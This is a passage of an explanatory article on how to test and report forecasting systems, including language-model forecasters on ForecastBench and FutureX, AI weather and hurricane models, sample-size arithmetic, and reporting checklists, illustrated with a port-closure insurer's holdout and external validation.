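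This check was a temporal holdout. Its 42 weeks all came from the 2007–08 flu season, so it tested the model on only one new winter. With so many candidate queries, some that were unrelated to flu were also bound to follow its winter peaks. Searches about high-school basketball did, because the basketball season runs through the winter.

In spring 2009, a new H1N1 flu spread outside the usual season, and Google's model underestimated it. Google revised the model that autumn, and it later overestimated flu. David Lazer and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2014 that the estimates had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, Google's estimate was about twice the CDC's figure.

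Lazer and colleagues also tried a simple projection from the CDC's older figures. Its average error was 0.31 percentage points, compared with 0.49 for Google's estimates. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.23, so the searches did contain useful information. One suspected cause of the overestimates was that Google's search engine had begun to suggest related searches, which changed what people looked up. A holdout from 2007–08 could not have revealed this later change. Google stopped publishing its estimates in 2015.

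### ForecastBench

*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tests language models on questions that have no known answer when forecasters submit their forecasts. The organisers release 500 questions every two weeks. Half are *market questions* from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. The other half are *dataset questions*, which software generates from sources such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict.

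In July 2026, the organisers reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, the top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on market questions. On a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions, 17 entries ranked above the superforecasters.

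The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, while the AI systems answered later questions, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment objects to measuring improving AI systems against a fixed human baseline. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the Forecasting Research Institute also acknowledges that the comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026. Failing to find a difference between the superforecasters and the AI systems also does not show that they perform equally well.

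On market questions, forecasters on the main leaderboard can copy the market, because they see each market's price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, compared 527 entries with that price, using results up to 11 August 2026. Of these, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none did significantly better after a correction for testing so many entries. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. Both beat the price in a test without the correction. Dominus considers this test fair because other people had singled out the two before the analysis.

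On the benchmark's scale for market questions, always answering 50% scores 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster | Score on market questions |
|---|---|
| The organisers' baseline models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

Most of the baseline models' apparent skill therefore came from the market, and they would have scored better by copying the price exactly. Two good forecasters will often agree, so a forecast close to the price doesn't prove copying. Half of the market questions had a price within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, so the crowd already considered them nearly settled.

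Scores from different dates are also hard to compare. The superforecasters' market score fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts had not changed. The scale depends on how well market prices predict the whole pool of questions, and the pool had become harder.

Entrants neither choose nor resolve ForecastBench's questions, so the questions are independent of the systems in one important way. But the dataset questions follow narrow templates. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* examines an early collection of 6,402 questions, of which 3,220 came from one conflict database. All of these asked whether a type of violence in some country would exceed its recent average, or ten times that average. Developers can tune a system on earlier rounds, and the next round is then close to a temporal holdout for that system.

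### FutureX

OpenForecaster had the highest accuracy on FutureX of the models that OpenForecaster's developers tested. FutureX draws on a wider range of sources. *FutureX* (2025) describes how researchers at ByteDance and three universities started with 2,008 websites and kept 195 after checks by language models and people. For most sites, a language model proposed question templates and a person chose among them. One template is for questions about which car will hold a given rank on a Chinese review site on a given date. The templates stay fixed while software fills in new dates and names, stores each forecast and later collects the answer from the website.

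*Futurex Online* lists the questions for 19 to 25 August 2026, which include Walmart's exact quarterly revenue, the number of runs in several baseball games, and how often the word "tariff" would appear in the minutes of the Federal Reserve's July meeting. Some of the outcomes already existed but had not been published, such as the number of diabetes prescriptions England recorded in 2025/26, a year that had ended in March. A system that found partial figures could do well on that question without predicting a future event.

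The question sources and answers are independent of most entrants' systems. The exception is ByteDance's own models, which were among the 25 systems in the first evaluation. A ByteDance model adds wrong options to some questions and extracts the answers from the websites. That model and a ByteDance entrant are unlikely to make the same mistake when the answer is one number on an official page, but more likely to when the answer depends on interpreting text.

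Fixed templates also allow entrants to practise. In *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (2026), the researchers gave some systems feedback on the previous week's resolved questions, then froze those systems for the scored week. This is a legitimate way to improve a forecaster, but part of the gain may apply only to the kinds of question in FutureX.

The leading systems change from week to week. FutureGPTv1 came first on the official eight-week ranking of 17 June 2026, according to its developers' paper, *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026). In *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*, Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) report results for the first three weeks of September for their own DeepForecaster models and several others. They also scored the models on 229 ForecastBench questions and on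 126 Polymarket questions from a single week.

| Model | FutureX, exact answers | ForecastBench, Brier score | Polymarket, Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2.6 | 84.7% | 0.175 | 0.172 |
| DeepForecaster-GRPO | 82.9% | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| DeepForecaster-PPO | 81.1% | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.7% | 0.199 | 0.153 |
| GPT-5.5 | 72.8% | 0.184 | 0.205 |
| Qwen3.6, the base of both DeepForecasters | 69.2% | 0.198 | 0.221 |
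| Human crowd | – | – | 0.134 |

Both DeepForecasters did better than their base model on all three tests, which is good evidence that the training helped. The order of the leading models is much less certain, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro came last of these six on ForecastBench but second on Polymarket. None of the models matched the human crowd on Polymarket.

### WeatherNext 3 in July and August 2026

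Weather forecasters can run a prospective test faster, because the outcomes are known within days. In *WeatherNext 3*, Rasp, Babenko and colleagues (2026) tested Google DeepMind's newest weather model on forecasts from 1 July to 11 August 2026. The model's training data ended on 30 June, so it could not have learned any of the outcomes. The researchers compared it mainly with AIFS, ECMWF's AI ensemble, and took both models' forecasts from the feeds that supply everyday users.

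WeatherNext 3's CRPS for the upper atmosphere was about 10% better on average in the first week of the forecast. At airport weather stations that were not in its training data, it was clearly better for temperature and humidity and about 5% better for wind speed.

The upper-air scores use gridded analyses from ECMWF, which also supplied the training data, so they have the weakness already described for retrospective weather scoring. The station test uses instrument readings instead, although WeatherNext 3 had trained on data from other stations in the same networks. US ground radar and rain gauges are more independent, since the model did not train on either. WeatherNext 3 scored better than AIFS when checked against both, but these results were noisy.

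Six weeks is a short test for forecasts that run for 15 days. The researchers started two forecasts a day, which makes 84, but most of them overlap. Fewer than three 15-day forecasts fit in the period without overlapping, and all the forecasts are from the northern summer. Rasp and colleagues warn against reading too much into small differences, and most of their results come from a test on the whole of 2024.

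Part of WeatherNext 3's lead over the older WeatherNext 2 may come from newer training data rather than a better design. In May 2026, ECMWF changed the physics model that produces the starting data for all these forecasts. WeatherNext 3 and AIFS had trained on some data from the new version, but WeatherNext 2 had not.

### Hurricanes in 2026

People outside Google check the accuracy of its hurricane forecasts. The US National Hurricane Center issues official forecasts for every tropical cyclone in the Atlantic and eastern North Pacific. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Lowry, 2026) reports data from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center. Up to 6 September 2026, Google DeepMind's model had predicted storm tracks more accurately than any other publicly available model in the Atlantic, eastern Pacific and central Pacific. It also beat the center's official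 track forecasts, by up to 30% at five days, and roughly matched them on storm strength. This was the second season in a row that it outdid the official forecasts.

The official forecast is not fully independent of the DeepMind model, which the center's forecasters began using in 2025, according to Meszaros (2026) in *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts*. The comparison therefore tests whether forecasters who can see the model's output improve on it by weighing it against other evidence. On average, they had not improved on the model's track forecasts in 2026.

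The September figures also contain no Atlantic hurricanes, because the first of the season, Isaias, did not form until October. It came ashore near Destin, Florida, as a Category 2 storm. Conventional models initially pointed to southeastern Louisiana, while DeepMind's pointed to the western Florida Panhandle from the start. This was a useful success on an important storm, but dozens of forecasts for one storm are far from independent.

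### When one cause affects every question

As in the earlier election example, a shared cause can make an overconfident forecaster rank first, no matter how many questions a test has. Paleka and colleagues also give a less extreme example, in which a hidden fair coin decides before the test whether every question has a 2/3 or a 1/3 chance of "yes". Nobody can know which, so a calibrated forecaster answers 50% throughout. Two overconfident forecasters also give the same answer throughout, one 2/3 and the other 1/3. Paleka and colleagues use a logarithmic score, but the Brier score ranks the forecasters in the same order.

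| Forecaster | Expected Brier score if "yes" is likelier | If "no" is likelier | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2/3 | 0.222 | 0.333 | 0.278 |
| Always 1/3 | 0.333 | 0.222 | 0.278 |
| Always 1/2 (calibrated) | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

The calibrated forecaster has the best average score across periods, but it should finish second in any one period. Adding questions from the same period makes this more certain, because each forecaster's score gets closer to its expected value.

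Testing over more periods makes an overconfident forecaster less likely to beat a calibrated one by luck. Suppose the overconfident forecaster guesses the direction independently in each period, and every period has many questions. It scores better across all periods only if it guesses right in more than three quarters of them. The chance of this is 50% with one period, 19% with five and about 5% with ten.

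Some people gamble like this on purpose. The winner of a 2022 forecasting contest said they chose their answers to maximise the chance of winning, not the chance that each answer was right. AI developers may do it by accident, because if many of them enter systems with different biases, the leading system is likely to be one whose bias happened to suit the period.

Results from live tournaments also vary from one period to the next. Metaculus has run live contests between AI bots and professional forecasters, and *AI forecasting in 2026* lists the results by quarter. The bots trailed by 11.3 points in the third quarter of 2024 and by 8.9 in the fourth, when the gap was no longer statistically significant. Over the next two quarters, the gap grew to 17.7 and 20.0 points. Someone who saw only the fourth-quarter result might have concluded that the bots were catching up.

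### How many questions a live test needs

Even without a shared cause, a small difference in skill takes many questions to detect. Suppose one forecaster's true Brier score is 0.01 better than another's, and the difference on single questions has a standard deviation of 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none, a test needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × 0.15² / 0.01² ≈ 1,760 questions.

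The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Detecting a difference of 0.02 would take about 440 questions, and detecting a difference of 0.005 would take about 7,060. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* gives a similar rule of thumb, that it takes more than 1,000 hard questions to tell a good forecaster from a great one.

The weaker forecaster often wins a small test. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) cites a simulated 50-question tournament in which a noisier forecaster beat a perfect one 24% of the time, despite a 6.5% difference between them.

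With the same standard deviation of 0.15, a comparison on the 126 Polymarket questions used by Chai and colleagues could reliably detect only differences of about 0.037. DeepForecaster-PPO led DeepSeek-V4-Pro by 0.006, which is far too little to show which is better. Its lead of 0.024 on the 229 ForecastBench questions is about 2.4 standard errors. That would be significant for two systems chosen beforehand, but it is weaker evidence here because the comparison picks out the best of seven.

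The standard deviation depends on how much the two forecasters disagree. Dominus gives a 95% interval for the superforecasters' advantage over the market price on 57 questions, and its width implies a standard deviation of only about 0.065. Their forecasts were often near the price, so the difference on most questions was small. With that standard deviation, about 330 questions would be enough to detect a difference of 0.01. A team can estimate the standard deviation from old forecasts before deciding how long to run a live test.

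The 1,760 questions also have to be independent. If the insurer's questions were as clustered as those in the earlier typhoon example, where the correction factor was 5.9, the team would need about 10,400. An insurer with 400 ports would collect that many fortnightly forecasts in a year, but they would cover only one typhoon season.

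## How to label and report each kind of result

Three published checklists already cover much of what a team should disclose about a test. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* lists 27 items to report in clinical prediction studies. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) provides 34 questions for judging such studies. *REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) lists 32 items for research in any field that uses a machine-learning model's performance as evidence for a scientific claim.

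This established guidance rests on agreement among experts. For TRIPOD+AI, 200 people took part in the second round of a survey about the items, and 28 attended the meeting that settled the list. *REFORMS* calls its items "reporting standards" in the preprint and "recommendations" in the journal version (2024).

### Sources, separation, leakage and scope in the existing guidance

Under TRIPOD+AI, authors describe their data sources "separately for the development and evaluation datasets" and give the dates of collection. Item 16 covers differences between the two datasets in healthcare setting, eligibility criteria, outcome and predictors. For the insurer's random holdout, the correct entry would be that there are none. REFORMS has a similar item on data sources that also covers the "source and process of ground-truth annotations", meaning who or what decided the right answers and how.

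TRIPOD+AI has a separate 13-item checklist for abstracts, which are all that many people read. The checklist covers data sources and confidence intervals but has no item for differences between the development and evaluation data, so readers may have to work out for themselves whether a score is internal.

TRIPOD+AI, REFORMS and PROBAST+AI largely agree that training and evaluation data should be kept separate. According to the TRIPOD+AI glossary, no participant should appear in both, and the evaluation data should not be used to tune or choose the model. REFORMS also covers duplicates and other dependencies between the two sets, such as several samples from one patient. One PROBAST+AI question is whether researchers avoided relying on "only apparent performance", the score on the training cases. A test can meet all these requirements and still share its whole pipeline with the training data.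 Moons and colleagues define external validation broadly, as a test on participants whose data were not used in development, so later patients at the same hospital qualify even if the same staff label them by the same rule.

Their "risk of bias" rating is easy to misread for the same reason. Assessors may at first rate a study's analysis as high risk if it had no external test. They can change this to low if the developers used a large dataset and validated internally, and the rest of the study raises no concerns. The rating concerns whether the reported score is close to the true one for the target population. A separate "applicability" rating covers whether the participants, predictors and outcome match a particular use. A team that quotes a low risk of bias for its holdout should also quote the applicability rating.

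The word "leakage" means different things in these documents. No TRIPOD+AI item uses it. In PROBAST+AI, it means that development data accidentally entered the evaluation. The REFORMS project page defines it more broadly as "a spurious relationship" between inputs and target that comes from collecting, sampling, preprocessing or modelling the data. The broader definition would include the link between detailed port questions and "yes" answers, but the narrower one would not. A team that reports "no leakage" should therefore explain which kinds it looked for. Kapoor and Narayanan complained in 2023 that existing checklists and model cards (short documents describing a model) did not address leakage. REFORMS and PROBAST+AI have since partly addressed this problem.

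Several PROBAST+AI questions would expose faults in the insurer's pipeline, although Moons and colleagues wrote them for healthcare. One is whether the predictors were recorded "without knowledge of outcome data". In the port data they were not, because the model that wrote each background paragraph had already read the outcome. Another is whether the outcomes were assessed without using the predictors. They were not, because one model produced both from the same article. A third is whether the rules for including cases gave a representative dataset. They did not, because quiet weeks are missing.

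REFORMS covers the scope of claims most fully. Authors name the population "about which the scientific claim is made", justify treating their data as representative of it, give "evidence of external validity", and list contexts in which they do not expect the findings to hold. The project page explains that many studies have no external validation and that authors are best placed to know the limits of their claims. TRIPOD+AI addresses scope more briefly, in an item on limitations and their effect on generalisability.

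### Gaps for forecasting systems, and what is known about compliance

TRIPOD+AI and PROBAST+AI apply only to healthcare. TRIPOD+AI did not consider large language models, though it suggests that many of its principles also apply to them. Kapoor and colleagues call these models a grey area for REFORMS, partly because providers can change them without adequate notice.

They also exclude predictive analytics, the everyday use of predictions inside a company, which is what the port insurer does. Their reasons are that the patterns need to hold only within the company, that the company mostly wants to know which of several models to use, and that it can often check easily whether predictions come true. They argue that this feedback is a better test than a checklist. This argument is persuasive for advertising clicks, which a platform counts by the million. But the insurer sees few closures, and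 if its own resolver decides what counts as a closure, the feedback repeats the resolver's mistakes.

None of the three has an item for recall. Anyone applying PROBAST+AI's leakage question to a commercial language model would usually have to answer "no information", because outsiders cannot inspect the training text. They also lack items for the search service and its date filter, the model that wrote the questions, and whether the forecaster could see a market price. These details can change a score by more than the difference between two leading systems. Xu and colleagues cite a pilot audit of 12 benchmark papers that found substantial gaps in disclosure. Some papers did not describe the *scaffold*, the code around a language model that runs its searches and tools, and none of the eight papers on agents reported the cost of running them.

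Most evidence on compliance with reporting standards comes from medicine, where compliance is poor. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for studies in which language models summarise medical text, cites a review of 216 publications, 211 of which referred to no reporting standard. The reviewers judged 192 to be at high risk of bias, mainly because the publications did not adequately document prompts, model versions and evaluation methods. Authors can report well without citing a standard, so the figure of 211 alone doesn't show bad reporting. These studies don't make forecasts, but prompts and model versions matter just as much in forecasting.

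*Machine Learning Prediction Models for Preeclampsia*, a review of models for a dangerous complication of pregnancy, used the older version of PROBAST instead of the AI version. This kept it comparable with earlier reviews. Also, so many studies did not report their leakage safeguards, tuning and calibration that the newer tool would mostly have measured missing information. A scoring system for comparing adherence to TRIPOD+AI between fields came out only in December 2025, 20 months after the guideline, in *Adherence to TRIPOD+AI guideline* (2025).

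A checklist can change what authors disclose. Kapoor and colleagues report that about half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, included code and data in 2018. In 2019, the conference introduced a checklist and recommended, but did not require, sharing both. The proportion rose to over 75%, though other changes that year may have contributed. Shared code can still contain errors, but other people have a chance to find them.

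### What each claim needs

The following table lists claims that teams commonly make and the weakest test that supports each one. It is a proposal and does not come from any of the three checklists.

| Claim | Weakest test that supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "The code learns something" | A same-pipeline holdout on which the system clearly beats the base-rate forecast | It may have learned a shortcut or the labeller's mistakes |
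| "Version B beats version A on this pipeline" | Both versions, fixed beforehand, on the same unused holdout, compared case by case | B may only be better at exploiting the pipeline |
| "The system predicts these events" | Cases from a full list that includes non-events, with independent labels and with the outcomes out of the system's reach | The result may not hold in other places or years |
| "It works in a new setting" | The frozen system on cases and labels from that setting | The next setting may be different |
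| "The method is better in general" | Systems built by each method on several independently made datasets, compared dataset by dataset | The datasets may resemble one another |
| "It improves decisions" | A controlled comparison of decisions made with and without the forecasts | People may use the forecasts differently later |

A prospective test can support the claim "the system predicts these events" because the system has no access to the outcomes when it makes its forecasts. A backtest can also prevent this access if the outcomes came after the language model's training and the team saved the input articles before the outcomes were known.

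A result from one new setting supports a claim about that setting. The guidance papers that Binuya and colleagues reviewed do not agree on how many validations are enough for a broader claim. They recommend that independent researchers do external validation, and they treat success on internal tests as a precondition for it. A team that wants to make a claim about more than one setting should test in several and report the spread of results as well as the average.

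Claims about methods require more evidence than claims about single systems, because they depend on the number of datasets, not the number of cases. If two equally good methods are compared on independent datasets, one or the other will win on all five of five datasets 6% of the time, and on all six of six 3% of the time. Five straight wins therefore fall just short of the usual 5% standard, even if each dataset contains a million cases. One dataset is not enough because results can differ between datasets. The recipe for training on news-generated questions, for example, improved a model's Brier score on FutureX but made it worse on Polymarket.

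Accuracy alone cannot support the claim that a system improves decisions. A forecast that arrives after the insurer has signed the policy is useless to the underwriter, the person who sets the price. The underwriter may also ignore a forecast or already know what it says. The papers in Binuya and colleagues' review treat effects on decisions as a separate step from validity. Recent ones recommend *net benefit*, which weighs correct alarms against false ones at the risk level where a doctor would act. Researchers can calculate net benefit from forecasts and outcomes alone, so it shows what would happen if everybody followed the forecasts. To find out what people do with the forecasts, the insurer could give them to a random half of its underwriters and compare the two groups' losses and premiums. For such studies in medicine, TRIPOD+AI refers researchers to separate guidelines, including DECIDE-AI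 for early trials of decision support and CONSORT-AI for clinical trials.

Using a forecast can also make it look inaccurate, as *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* points out. If doctors treat the patients a model flags and the treatment works, fewer of them have the predicted event. Suppose the insurer forecasts claims and warns its clients, who then send their ships elsewhere. Claims fall below the forecast, and the avoided claims count as forecast error in an accuracy score. A comparison with clients who received no warning would show the benefit.

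### A label that names what the test shares with training

Under item 16 of TRIPOD+AI, a team lists the differences between its training and test data. A long list of minor differences can hide that the same model labelled both sets. For the label proposed here, the team instead states whether the test shares each of five features with the training data.

- *Sources*: the outlets, hospitals, registries or instruments that supplied the cases.
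- *Selection*: the rules, including cleaning, that decided which events became cases.
- *Labels*: the people, program or definition that decided the outcomes.
- *Period*: the dates of the events.
- *Team*: the people who chose and ran the test.

This list omits the forecaster's input articles because they are part of the system under test, and scoring because it belongs with the baseline. The result's label includes the team that ran the test because developers can choose which of their results to publish, even though running the test themselves doesn't change the cases or their labels.

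Applied to tests described earlier, the label looks like this:

| Test | Sources | Selection | Labels | Period | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer's random holdout | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared | Shared |
| OpenForecaster on questions from five new outlets | New | Partly shared | Partly shared | New | Shared |
| Epic's updated sepsis model in four health systems | Shared | Partly shared | New | New | Partly shared |
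| Insurer's test on port-authority records | New | New | New | New | Shared |

The entries for the sepsis model reflect the local tuning on earlier records, Epic's advice on which patients to leave out, and the researchers' own definition of sepsis. Calling this test "external validation" would overstate its independence, and calling it a "temporal holdout" would understate it, so the five entries are more informative than either label. If a single name is needed, "partly independent test" fits best.

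### Fields to report beside the score

A label describes the kind of test but not its quality. Six more fields cover most of what a reader needs to judge a score.

| Field | What to write | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze date | The day the team froze the system, and the language model's training cutoff | Proposal |
| Looks at the test data | How often anyone, or any automated agent, saw a score on these cases before the final one | Proposal |
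| Cases and clusters | The number of cases, the number of events among them, and the number of storms, ports or patients they come from | Case numbers: established. Clusters: established for hospitals and similar groups |
| Baseline | The score of the base-rate forecast, the market price or the current method on the same cases | Established in REFORMS |
| Interval | A 95% interval for the difference from the baseline, corrected for clusters | Intervals: established. Applying them to the difference: proposal |
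| Known leaks | Every leak found, the cases it affects and how the team searched | Addressing leakage: established in REFORMS and PROBAST+AI. Describing the search: proposal |

The number of looks has to include automated ones. If an agent tries 500 versions overnight and sees a score for each, the team should report 500 looks, even though no person saw the scores. Someone who reads individual test cases and then edits the prompts can bias the result more with a single look, so the team should report that separately.

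### The port forecaster's report

The insurer's team froze its forecaster on 1 March 2026. On the 2,000 held-back questions, the forecaster had a Brier score of 0.14, compared with 0.21 for the base-rate forecast. That base-rate score means that 30% of the questions resolved "yes", far more often than ports actually close.

For an external test, the team used logs published by the authorities of 60 insured ports. Over the 18 fortnights from 2 March to 8 November, the logs covered 1,080 port-fortnights, of which 54 (5%) included a closure. The team kept all 54 and drew 126 of the others at random. This reduced the number of logs to check and made closures 30% of the cases, as in the holdout, so a difference in closure frequency could not explain a difference in score. The forecaster read only articles that the team's crawler had saved before each fortnight began. On these 180 cases it scored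 0.20, against 0.21 for the base rate.

| | Held-back questions | Port-authority records |
|---|---|---|
| Label | Same-pipeline holdout: shares sources, selection, labels, period and team | External validation: shares team only |
| Freeze date | 1 March 2026 (training cutoff January 2026) | 1 March 2026 (training cutoff January 2026) |
| Looks before the final score | 4 | 0 |
| Cases | 2,000, with 600 closures | 180, with 54 closures |
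| Clusters | 40 storms, strikes and other events | 18 fortnights |
| Brier score | 0.14 | 0.20 |
| Base-rate forecast | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Gain if all cases are independent | 0.07 ± 0.007 | 0.01 ± 0.022 |
| Gain corrected for clusters | 0.07 ± 0.016 | 0.01 ± 0.030 |
| Known leaks | Wording of some questions hints at the answer | None found in 200 saved articles |
| Not tested | Quiet weeks, ports the trade press ignores | Ports without logs, closures at their usual frequency |

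The difference between the two forecasts' squared errors has a standard deviation of 0.15 per case. The uncorrected margins are 1.96 × 0.15 / √n, where n is the number of cases. The corrected margins assume a correlation of 0.1 between cases in the same cluster, which gives design effects of 5.9 and 1.9.

The external gain could be anything from −0.02 to 0.04, so the team cannot tell whether the forecaster beats the base rate on real closures. But it can tell that at least part of the holdout gain did not carry over, because the drop from 0.07 to 0.01 is 0.06 ± 0.034. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 to 200 cases of the rarer outcome, and the external test has only 54. With closures at 30%, the team would need 334 cases to include 100 closures. Reliably detecting a gain as small as 0.01 would take about 1,760 independent cases.

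The forecaster's probabilities would probably also be too high in ordinary use. A forecaster that always answers 30% gets a Brier score of 0.21 when 30% of ports close. When 5% close, it gets 0.11, while one that always answers 5% gets 0.0475. The team could estimate the effect on its own forecaster by giving each of the 126 fortnights without a closure a weight of about eight, since they represent 1,026 such fortnights.

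Here is a misleading summary of these results:

> Validated on 2,180 unseen cases, our forecaster cuts the error of port-closure forecasts by 31%.

The arithmetic is correct. The average Brier score over all 2,180 cases is 0.145, which is 31% below 0.21. But 92% of the cases came from the forecaster's own pipeline, so the large holdout hides the external result. "Validated" and "unseen" both suggest that the whole test was independent. An accurate summary is only slightly longer:

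> Our forecaster clearly beat the base rate on held-back questions from its own pipeline, with a Brier score of 0.14 against the base rate's 0.21. But on 180 cases from port-authority records, it scored 0.20 against the base rate's 0.21, a difference that could be due to chance.

The results support the claim that the code learns something, but not yet that the system predicts port closures. They contain no information about whether it helps an underwriter.

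### When no external data exist

If no port authority had published its logs, the team would have only the holdout and could make only the first two claims in the table. It could write: "We found no independent record of closures. These results describe questions that our pipeline generates from trade news, and we do not know how well the forecaster predicts closures at insured ports." Plans for an external test belong under future work, which has its own item in TRIPOD+AI, rather than in the summary of results.

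The team can still make its test partly independent. Two employees who haven't seen the recorded answers could label 200 of the held-back questions from terminal notices, which would replace the labels and leave the rest of the test unchanged. A classifier given only the wording of the questions would show how accurately a shortcut based on wording alone can predict the answers. The team can also start recording forecasts for every insured port and noting the outcomes by hand, which will produce external data within months.

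Outsiders may have the data that the team lacks, but they need access to the frozen system to run a test. A promise to share it on request is not enough. Kapoor and colleagues cite a study of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share their data if asked. The study's researchers could not get the data for 1,669 of the papers (93%).

### When the two results disagree

A team should first check whether the two results differ by more than chance would explain, as they do in the port example. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* criticises the common shortcut of calling a model validated if the interval from the external test includes the original score. A model passes this check more easily when the test is small. With 180 independent cases, the insurer's external interval has an upper limit of 0.032, which excludes the holdout gain of 0.07. With 20 cases and the same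 result, the upper limit would be 0.076, and the forecaster would pass.

Next, the team can look for the cause by changing one feature at a time. Suppose 400 of the held-back questions concern ports whose older logs are available. The team scores its existing forecasts for those questions against the logs instead of the resolver's answers. If the gain falls from 0.07 to 0.03, the labels account for 0.04 of the 0.06 drop, and the remaining 0.02 comes from sources, selection, period or chance. The team can then improve the resolver. If the gain stays at 0.07, the labels are sound for those ports, and the team should look at how articles become questions.

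The summary should lead with whichever result bears on the claim. For a claim about real closures, that is the external result, even though it is less precise. Averaging the two would produce a number that describes no population and depends mostly on how many questions the team generated. The same applies if the external score is higher. The new cases may be easier, so the team should compare the baseline's score on both sets before crediting the system with an improvement.

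### When the external labels are worse

Independent labels can be less accurate than the ones they replace. A harbour clerk may enter closures a week late or leave out short ones. Even medical experts disagree. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study in which seven radiologists checked 100 chest X-rays for signs of pneumonia, and all of them agreed on only 52. Better measurements can also lower a score. A model trained on hospital data in which a predictor was recorded loosely may do worse at a new hospital that follows a stricter protocol.

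A team that suspects the external labels can work out how bad they would have to be to explain the result. Assume that the forecaster is calibrated and that the errors in the logs are random, with as many missed closures as invented ones. If the share of wrong labels is e and the share of closures is r, the measured gain over the base rate is the true gain multiplied by

1 − e / (r(1 − r)).

With 30% closures, r(1 − r) is 0.21. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a true gain of 0.07 shrinks to about 0.053. It would shrink to 0.01 only if 18% of the labels, or about 32 of the 180, were wrong.

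The insurer can check this by comparing 50 randomly chosen log entries with ship-tracking data. If it finds no mistakes, the error rate is very likely below 6%. Errors at that rate would only have reduced a gain of 0.07 to 0.05, so bad logs would not explain the result. If it finds ten mistakes, the team should correct the labels for all 180 cases and rescore them before using the external score. The people making the corrections should not see the forecasts, or they may settle doubtful cases in the forecaster's favour.

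The formula does not apply to systematic errors. If authorities leave short closures out of their logs to protect a port's reputation, a forecaster loses points for correctly predicting them, and one that never predicts them gains an advantage. The report should then give the score against both sets of labels, the number of cases where the labels differ, and an example of each kind of disagreement.
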